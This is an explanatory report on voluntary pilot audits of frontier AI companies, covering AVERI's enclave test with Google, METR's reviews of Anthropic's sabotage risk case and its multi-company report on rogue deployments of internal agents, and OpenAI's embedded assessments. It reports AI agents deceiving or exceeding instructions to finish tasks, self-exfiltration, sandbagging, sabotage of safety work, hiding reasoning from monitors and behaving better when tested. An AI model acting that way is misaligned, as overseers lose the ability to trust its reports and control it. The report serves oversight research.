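# Voluntary pilot audits of AI companies' safety, security and governance, and what they cannot guarantee without common standards

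## What is an audit of an AI company, and what is a minimum safety floor?

An audit of an AI company is an outside examination of how the company manages the risks of its technology. The auditor uses evidence that the public cannot see to check the company's claims and judge its systems or practices against stated criteria. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2025, several of them have let outsiders examine parts of their work, such as their security controls or the AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that they run internally. These pilot audits are early, voluntary trials from which both sides also learn how to do such an examination, and some fall short of a full audit. Each pilot has used its own criteria because companies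 and governments have not agreed on a minimum level of safety that every company must meet.

### Checking claims and judging practices

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as two tasks carried out by an independent third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards.

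A company can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a company states that only forty employees can copy the weights of its newest model. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.) The auditor goes through the access records, counts forty people and confirms the claim. The auditor cannot tell from the records whether forty is too many without a standard on who may have access to weights. Without one, the auditor has only a professional opinion, and the company can answer with its own. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that auditing needs "a meaningful set of safety and security standards", and strong incentives for companies to comply with them.

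The definition doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be. A few weeks examining one model and several years working inside the company could both qualify, so the same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or grades of confidence in an audit's findings.

### The parts of an audit

Restaurant inspections have the same parts as an audit of an AI company, and they are easier to picture.

| Part | Restaurant inspection | Audit of an AI company |
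|---|---|---|
| Subject: who is under examination | One restaurant | One company |
| Scope: which things, risks and dates the auditor covers | The kitchen and cold store, on the day of the visit | The protection of one model's weights, from March to May |
| Criteria: the rules or levels the auditor applies | The town's food hygiene code | A security standard, or the company's own policy |
| Evidence: what the auditor goes by | Thermometer readings, cleaning records, a talk with the cook | Access logs, internal documents, staff interviews, a trial break-in |
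| Auditor: who does the judging | An inspector whom the owner does not employ | An outside organisation with no stake in the result |
| Report: what others receive | Findings, a grade, a list of repairs | A full report for the company's board, often with a shorter public version |

An audit's scope and criteria determine how much assurance a good result provides. For example, an inspector who finds a restaurant kitchen clean on Tuesday doesn't learn whether it is clean on Saturday night, or whether the owner's other branch is clean. The pilots at AI companies have mostly been aspect-specific audits, which cover one part of a company's practice.

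Three other kinds of scrutiny resemble an audit, and press coverage often confuses them with it. One is a model test, in which testers run an AI model on set tasks to see what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer network or whether it deceives its user. The result applies to that model under those conditions. An auditor can use it as evidence but also needs to examine the company, much as a restaurant inspector can use a laboratory's salmonella test of the soup but also checks that the refrigerator works. A model could pass every behavioural test while the company kept its weights on a poorly secured server. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early essay from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, separates model evaluations from audits of training, deployment, security and governance.

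A certificate, like the sticker in the restaurant's window, records that somebody found the criteria met on a certain date, but not the reasoning. That is enough when the criteria are fixed and public. Miles Brundage, who led the writing of the definition above, likes the example of a vacuum cleaner whose batteries independent laboratories have tested for fire safety. The buyer does not need to read the laboratory's report. A similar mark on an AI company would mean little today, because the buyer could not know what the company had to do to earn it.

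Public scorecards compare many AI companies from the outside. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the latest of these, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on a shared list of indicators and has an independent review panel. Scorecards therefore judge companies by common criteria, which the pilot audits lack. But their graders depend largely on what companies publish or volunteer, and do not examine the companies from the inside.

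### Three kinds of criteria

An auditor can assess a company against its own claims, its own safety framework, or a standard common to all companies. The same practice can pass under one of these and fail under another.

An auditor who checks a company's claims is like a restaurant inspector who compares the menu with the delivery notes to see whether the fish listed as fresh that morning arrived that morning. If an AI company claims that it tested a model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, the auditor can look for the test records. This catches false statements, but it also favours companies that promise little, because they have fewer claims that could prove false.

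A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them, much like a restaurant's own hygiene manual. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. An auditor who uses the framework as criteria checks whether the company keeps its own rules. This is more demanding than checking whether a given statement is true, because the company committed to the rules before it knew what its next model could do.

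Still, the company wrote the rules and can rewrite them. The rules may also have gaps. Brundage and colleagues drew up a list of risks and compared it with the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies fully covered information security, but only partly covered misuse of models by criminals, unintended behaviour by the models, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. If a framework omits a risk, an auditor who applies that framework has no grounds to object to how the company handles it. Vague wording has much the same effect. If a company promises to act once a model becomes "significantly" more dangerous, the auditor has nothing to measure. The Future of Life Institute asks companies for measurable thresholds.

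Company rules can have legal backing and still differ from one company to another. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how this works under SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get the power to verify what they say. A state official may therefore be checking a company largely against practices that the company chose. GovAI sees a reason for this arrangement, since companies hold much of the technical expertise and AI changes too fast for rules to be fixed early.

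A common standard is like the town's hygiene code, which applies to every restaurant, including the one with no manual. A minimum safety floor is a common standard that requires the same minimum level of safety, security and governance from all companies. Companies may exceed the floor and can still describe in their frameworks how they do so.

Two companies can each pass an audit against their own framework while accepting very different levels of risk. Suppose one company's framework requires extra safeguards as soon as a model gives a beginner real help with a biological weapon, while a rival's requires them only when the model helps a trained biologist. If both companies follow their frameworks, both get favourable reports, even though the rival accepts far more risk. Actual audits have this problem too. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a newsletter article, developers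 see risks differently and do not use standardised measures, so outsiders can hardly compare the results.

### Outcomes, procedures and rules for auditors

A floor can require outcomes or procedures. A food code, for example, can limit the bacteria in cooked chicken, which is an outcome, or require the cook to heat the chicken to a given temperature, which is a procedure. For an AI company, an outcome might be that a well-funded criminal group cannot steal the weights of its most capable model. A procedure might be that the company hires outsiders every year to attempt a break-in, then fixes any weaknesses within thirty days of their discovery.

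Requirements for outcomes leave companies free to choose their methods, and they do not go out of date when the technology changes. But it is very hard to measure the chance of a theft or an accident that has not happened. Requirements for procedures are easier to check because procedures leave records that an auditor can inspect quickly, but a company may carry out every step and remain unsafe. Brundage and colleagues take a warning from financial auditing, where attention to procedure can lead auditors to miss problems in the system as a whole, and they want AI auditors to avoid criteria that turn into box-ticking. A workable floor would probably need both kinds of requirement.

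Rules for companies are also easy to confuse with rules for auditors. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by the NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, notes that anything styled as an audit will need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI, has issued a first standard for auditors, called AEF-1. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold one that would settle questions such as when a company should give auditors information about training and whether auditors should work on company laptops. In September 2026, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* still found no standard for what a rigorous audit entails. Even a perfect audit standard would not amount to a safety floor, because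 an auditor could follow every rule on access and independence and still have no rule for how many people may copy a model's weights.

### Safety, security and governance

In a frontier AI company, safety concerns the harm its models may cause, either because a malicious user directs them or because they behave in ways nobody intended. Safety practices include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, filtering its inputs and outputs to block harmful requests, and monitoring what AI agents do inside the company. Monitoring is needed because of internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. An agent with broad permissions on the company's computers can do damage even if customers never use it.

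Security is the protection of the company's models, data and computers against theft and tampering. Security measures include limiting who can access the model weights, paying specialists to attack the company's systems (penetration testing), and planning how to respond to a break-in. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and they suspect that many more cases have not become public.

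Governance is how the company makes decisions about safety and security. An auditor of governance checks who has the authority to stop a release, whether records show how the company decided on past releases, what written rules apply to internal deployment, and whether employees can raise concerns without fear of losing their jobs.

Each area depends on the others. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, so one weak password can undo months of good safety work. If commercial managers pressure the people who write the test reports, an auditor should trust those reports less, however careful the tests look. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the unit of analysis, even when a particular audit covers only one area.

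### Why voluntary pilots came first

By 2025 the leading companies had published safety frameworks and were releasing long reports on their own model tests, but outsiders could not check these documents. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, wrote that customers and governments had to trust what the companies said about the tests, and that nobody forced the companies to run them or to report them in any particular way. Publishing more would have helped only up to a point, because some details, such as exactly how a model might help someone make a weapon, are too dangerous to publish, and others are trade secrets. NTIA also points out that people who evaluate their own organisation may be more forgiving than outsiders.

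The obvious remedy was an outside examiner with confidential access, which mostly only the companies could grant. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no better access than an ordinary user. The few who had more access worked under individual, confidential contracts, and the company could influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators published. No audit yet fully met their definition. Regulators therefore had little to copy, and the first attempts had to be experiments with willing companies.

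Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, founded a US nonprofit to promote such audits, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its launch was announced in January 2026, when it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking. Kahn quotes Brundage as saying "We're a think tank", and AVERI does not intend to become an audit firm. Accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups are expected to do the auditing. AVERI does want to help run pilots, though, and Brundage describes the aim as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

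On 27 August 2026, AVERI published the result of one such pilot, with Google. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot addressed a problem of mutual distrust. Evaluators who test a model through the company's own interface reveal their questions to the company, and those questions may be used to train later models. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but companies almost never share their weights. The pilot used a secure enclave, a sealed section of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The parties approved the code in advance, and a hardware check was meant to prove that the enclave ran only that code. Google's weights and AVERI's questions then entered the enclave encrypted. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered the questions, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety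 Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method could work but not how the model performed. In the terms set out above, this was a model test, and nobody examined Google's security or its decisions. The model was a small, cheap one that fitted on a single chip. According to MINT Research, the double-blind guarantee also had gaps. AVERI knew and accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the hardware check, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing for part of the proof. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. By the project's estimate, encryption added less than 5 per cent to the computing. The larger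 expense was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

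## What did the first outside reviews of risks from AI agents inside companies examine?

The pilot with Google tested how one model answered questions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has run two pilots that instead examined whether the AI agents companies use for their own work could act against those companies. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended.

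METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, dated 28 October 2025, examines whether the evidence supported Anthropic's written argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, covers agents at four companies, and METR gathered much of the evidence itself. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for such work but accepts access to models and usage credits from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

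| | Review of Anthropic's report | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's written case about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| Question | Does the evidence support Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage is very low? | Could agents start running without human knowledge or permission, and withstand efforts to stop them? |
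| Period | Early summer 2025, with evidence mostly up to 20 August | 16 February to 16 March 2026 |
| Evidence | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers, talks with staff, METR's earlier tests | New tests of the most capable internal models, non-public information, public sources |
| Company's power over the text | Review of the whole text before publication | Approval of non-public information, and a right to leave unannounced |
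| Form of the result | A rating for each of Anthropic's claims | A pooled conclusion about agents at the four companies |
| Pass mark | None | None |

### Anthropic's case about its own models

Anthropic wrote its Summer 2025 *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that might come later (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for models that are highly capable at AI research, and Anthropic expected to need this kind of argument about sabotage risk for any model that crossed it. Claude Opus 4 had not crossed it, so no decision under the framework depended on the result.

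Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The word "later" widens the definition to include actions that cause no immediate catastrophe. For example, an agent that quietly spoiled a safety experiment might leave the company less able to control a more capable model a year afterwards.

The company examined nine ways this could happen. In the company's own research, an agent might do deliberately poor work on safety projects in general, sabotage particular ones, plant flaws in code for future models to exploit, or corrupt those models' training data. It might also leak information to harm its developer, copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. The other two are sabotage at other AI developers and sabotage of major governments' decisions.

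Three general claims about Opus 4 carried much of the argument:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially when it had to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when somebody instructed it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic supported the claim about hiding by pointing to earlier models, the general limits of Opus 4, and three purpose-built tests. In one test, the model received a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and had to complete the side task without being caught. Opus 4 did poorly enough that Anthropic counted the result as support for its claim. Anthropic added that it was not highly confident these tests had drawn out the model's full ability, so a better-prompted model might have done noticeably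 better.

Its overall conclusion was that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic did not give a precise probability because it did not think the pathways were understood well enough for its staff to agree on one. It said the conclusion rested on the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and a set of monitoring and security measures that Anthropic called incomplete. If any of these weakened substantially, the risk could rise substantially.

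Anthropic found that the argument also covered Claude Opus 4.1, a close successor, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both of those newer models were already out when the report appeared in late October, so it was already missing some of the models Anthropic had released.

### What METR received, and how it checked

The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the report with its proposed redactions. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team received the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier assessments of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Opus 4 was below the company's autonomy threshold. Anthropic also allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested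 an early version of the model.

A company that chooses which documents to hand over may leave out important ones. METR therefore sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions on which its judgement would depend, and asked the company to confirm or deny each with a brief explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently lower its measured abilities. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason to think the model's written reasoning was misleading. A third was that the model had shown no sign, at any point in training, of deliberately doing badly in tests. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers cannot tell whether the company confirmed every point.

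METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees who had not seen them believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with the relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews. By the time the review came out, METR had done one such interview and noticed no substantial inconsistency. This is weak evidence, since one employee is unlikely to have known the whole history of a model's training.

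The follow-up questions were more productive. METR asked for details on five matters, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring, a "deceptive AI" persona that early versions of the model had shown, and whether any employee had raised a formal complaint connected with the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its framework.

Another question concerned the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may stop writing them without changing its behaviour, which makes the text weaker evidence. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure in training had been negligible. When METR pressed for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not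 have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who saw only the finished report would have had no reason to ask about this pressure.

METR had no direct way to check the accuracy of Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", a measure of the computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It had to rely on Anthropic's explanation of its calculations. The estimates helped to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

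Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which METR found relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic cited the danger of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR thought that both reasons applied and that the balance was reasonable. Only the details about differences between models mattered to METR's own assessment. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise those details, and the public version then outlined what METR had seen.

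The two organisations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. It made no changes and agreed to link to the review. METR understood that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information and would not judge the conclusions, but this understanding was informal.

### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR rated Anthropic's main claims on two scales, whether the company had given adequate information and whether its analysis was rigorous, and then stated whether it agreed. It gave no claim the worst rating, "critical", which was for a flaw severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. It agreed that each of the nine pathways added little risk and that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, and it "mostly" agreed with the claims about hiding and about goals. Overall, it agreed that the risk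 of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low.

The disagreements are more informative than the ratings. Anthropic had argued that a model with a hidden bad motive would have to reason about how to conceal it, and that this reasoning would appear in its chain of thought. METR objected that the model might not need to reason about it, because training could have made it a habit not to mention such motives, much as a person can avoid a subject without deciding to. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4 but thought Anthropic had ruled it out too confidently.

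METR also questioned the tests themselves, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic believed it could largely rule this out, again because it expected the recognition to appear in the model's written reasoning. METR thought that telling a test from real work might be simple enough to leave no trace there. It also gave little weight to trials in which investigators had uncovered flaws that researchers had planted in a model, because those flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, while METR was worried about rare and subtle ones.

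METR raised another issue it classed as significant, about the pathways in which an agent sabotages particular safety projects or corrupts training data. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of these actions. That complexity depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought current systems might conceivably manage such sabotage at a company that took none.

Despite these objections, METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 had very limited capabilities and earlier models had given no cause for alarm. The favourable result thus depended more on the model's weakness than on the strength of the tests, and the same tests would be less reassuring about a more capable model. Anthropic agreed, and expected to need much stronger assessments and safeguards for models in the near future.

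METR made recommendations to address these gaps. It asked Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and to share the records with reviewers, because a report of no worrying incidents means little unless someone has looked for them systematically. It wanted tests that could set an upper limit on a model's ability to do tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours. It suggested testing the company's monitors on models with known faults and on incidents already identified. It also suggested removing discussions of scheming from training data, avoiding unnecessary training pressure on the model's reasoning, and predicting a model's performance in advance so that unexpected results would be easier to notice.

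Anthropic improved its argument in response to some of the reviewer's criticism before publication. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The drop somewhat understates the changes, because a few of the issues in the final version were new.

### From one model to a whole company

The review of Anthropic's report already went beyond testing a model, but it still started from a particular model. METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 for OpenAI in August 2025 did too. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August called that evaluation a big step forward, partly because OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist made METR more confident in its measurements.

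A test just before release is poorly timed if the risk lies inside the company. Suppose a company lets its engineers use a model as an agent from February and releases it in May. A test at the end of April would come after the model had worked on the company's own code for nearly three months. The company may also have a stronger model that it never intends to release, which no pre-release test would cover.

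Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Two companies could run identical agents. If one monitors every agent and investigates each alert, while the other monitors half of them and lets the alerts pile up, their risks differ in a way that no test of the model would reveal. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also says that risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally.

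By the autumn of 2025, METR had decided to assess companies periodically instead of timing its assessments to launches. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November contains a plan to assess "each company as an entity" and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. The assessor would examine what each company's best agents could do during a set period, what those agents were allowed to access, and who monitored them.

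An assessment of a whole company relies more heavily on what the company tells the testers than a test of a model does, because testers can measure a model's abilities themselves but can seldom observe how thousands of employees use it. The findings can also go out of date quickly, since a company might introduce a new model or widen its agents' permissions the day after the assessed period ends. METR therefore designed the exercise to be repeated.

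### The procedure of the Frontier Risk Report

METR tried this approach for the first time with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, beginning in February 2026. The exercise ran as follows.

1. METR sought information from each company that the public cannot see. The companies told it about the capabilities of their models, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their progress was moving.
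2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. The raw version matters because a tidied summary could omit the very passages that a tester wants to read.
3. METR tested the models and combined the results with the companies' information and with public sources. According to METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026, the evidence on capabilities included four of METR's own sets of standard tasks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to determine how to imitate sunlight.
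4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
5. Each company approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose. It could have details removed or made anonymous. Until it gave this approval, it could also leave the exercise without any public notice.
6. METR considered whether the removed details mattered to its conclusions. Its published statement is that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company had withheld from the public any additional information that was important to those conclusions.
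7. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

In 2026 the companies controlled particular facts, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole, and METR decided its own conclusions. METR regarded the lack of an approval right as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. In the 2025 review, Anthropic could inspect the entire document before publication, and only an informal understanding protected METR's conclusions.

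METR held secrets from four competitors at once, so it also had to handle them carefully internally. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels, from public information to material that only a small group inside METR may see.

### What METR concluded about the agents

METR examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a deployment would survive various degrees of security and monitoring. METR grouped the evidence by whether the agents had the means, whether they had a motive, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity.

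In assessing the agents' means, METR found that they were doing significant engineering work at the companies. They could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were considerably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would require.

The evidence on agents' motives came from public reports, incidents companies had disclosed privately, and cheating in METR's own tests. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive steps or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. Misbehaving to finish a task is a concern for anyone who gives such an agent broad permissions, though it is much weaker evidence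 of a lasting plan against the company than an attempt to gain power would be.

On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in writing on hard tasks, so monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and were not always dependable. METR drew on information about the models' design, its own experiments, and an exercise in which one of its researchers tested the monitoring from inside Anthropic. It also relied on the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An outsider without access to the companies could hardly have obtained this sort of evidence.

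METR concluded overall that internal agents in February and March 2026 "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but lacked the means to make them highly robust. A deployment of significant scale could not have stayed hidden from an active investigation by the company or withstood a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR did not conclude that a rogue deployment had occurred.

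The reassuring half of this judgement depends on somebody at the company starting an investigation, so it offers less comfort if nobody notices that anything is wrong. METR also warned that the judgement could soon be out of date, because it expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. Newer models soon followed, and METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

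### What lay outside the scope, and what the companies could withhold

Both pilots examined harm that begins with an AI system's own actions. Anthropic excluded cases in which people who intend harm play a central role, such as a novice using a chatbot to make a biological weapon. The Frontier Risk Report covered only misalignment risks from agents in internal use, and its final assessment covered one form of these risks, rogue deployment. Neither pilot assessed a company's governance or its defences against outside thieves.

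The Frontier Risk Report pools its results. Each of the four companies received a private report about itself, while the public report gives METR's conclusions about internal agents in general. The public report includes some information about individual companies, such as an appendix with the findings of the monitoring exercise at Anthropic and other material from that company, but METR tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. Customers cannot tell from the headline conclusion which company controls its agents best. Pooling probably made it easier for competitors to take part, but it also removed much of the pressure that a poor individual result would have put on a company.

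No company could pass or fail either exercise. In 2025 METR judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported the company's conclusion, without setting a level of risk that would be too high. In 2026 it described what agents could do, again without setting a limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for stricter checks. Cotra points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Without such methods, a pass mark for rogue deployments would have little basis.

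METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn unannounced, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began the exercise and left when the findings looked bad. METR also used its subjective judgement to decide which redactions to note publicly, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details that METR did not think important enough to flag.

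METR's need for good relations with the companies also influenced the work. METR gave this as a reason for the silent exit and for its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It still stands by its conclusions. Many careful authors would leave out such claims anyway, but the omissions here tended to favour the companies, and readers cannot judge what they missed.

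### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. Its website lists another exercise for August to October 2026, but the assessments it published in October and November cover only Anthropic. No second report covering several companies seems to have appeared by early December.

The reviews of Anthropic's own reports, by contrast, continued. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This verdict was harsher than any in the 2025 review, and it shows that a reviewer who depends on a company's cooperation can still publish an unwelcome finding.

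The terms of these reviews varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes used only Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers had started before the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which a METR team received access similar to an employee's.

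Two publications of 5 November 2026 drew on much more non-public material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The public could check less of the evidence behind METR's conclusions than in 2025, when the redactions had been small and METR had thought only a few of them relevant to its findings.

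## What can evaluators placed inside AI companies see and report?

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside them). GovAI defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. At an AI company, evaluators on site can examine things that would be very hard to send elsewhere, such as the live system that monitors the company's agents.

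### The four assessments at OpenAI

Each organisation investigates a different question and has different access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three of the assessments, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the fourth.

| Organisation | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, some researchers |
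| METR | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and what did the company's tests and monitors miss? | Versions saved during that run, records of the model's work in training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended)? | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, their raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
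| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in a training run? | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |

Apollo has the most explicit criteria. It will check four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not draw out attempts at subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving readable traces, a clean record in tests and internal use is much less reassuring. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo and OpenAI have already studied together how scheming risks change in the later stages of training.

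METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the training run and resources agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI also wants METR to assess the company's monitors, which the two organisations recently stress-tested together. The agreement on that second assessment is still preliminary.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and points to a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

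GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls that restrict those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's four assessments focus on alignment and, to a lesser extent, monitoring. None is mainly about permissions and security controls, even though a failure of such controls at OpenAI did much to prompt the demand for embedded evaluators.

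### Who decides what the evaluators see and publish

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Having its refusals made public gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse lightly.

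Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. Payment for the other three may differ. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could not tell the public if it found that such a model had deceived its testers. This is a serious limit because unreleased models can do harm inside a company, which is a main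 reason for putting evaluators there.

Transluce's complete findings go to OpenAI's overseers on the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes over access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

Apollo's terms differ on a few points. It will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

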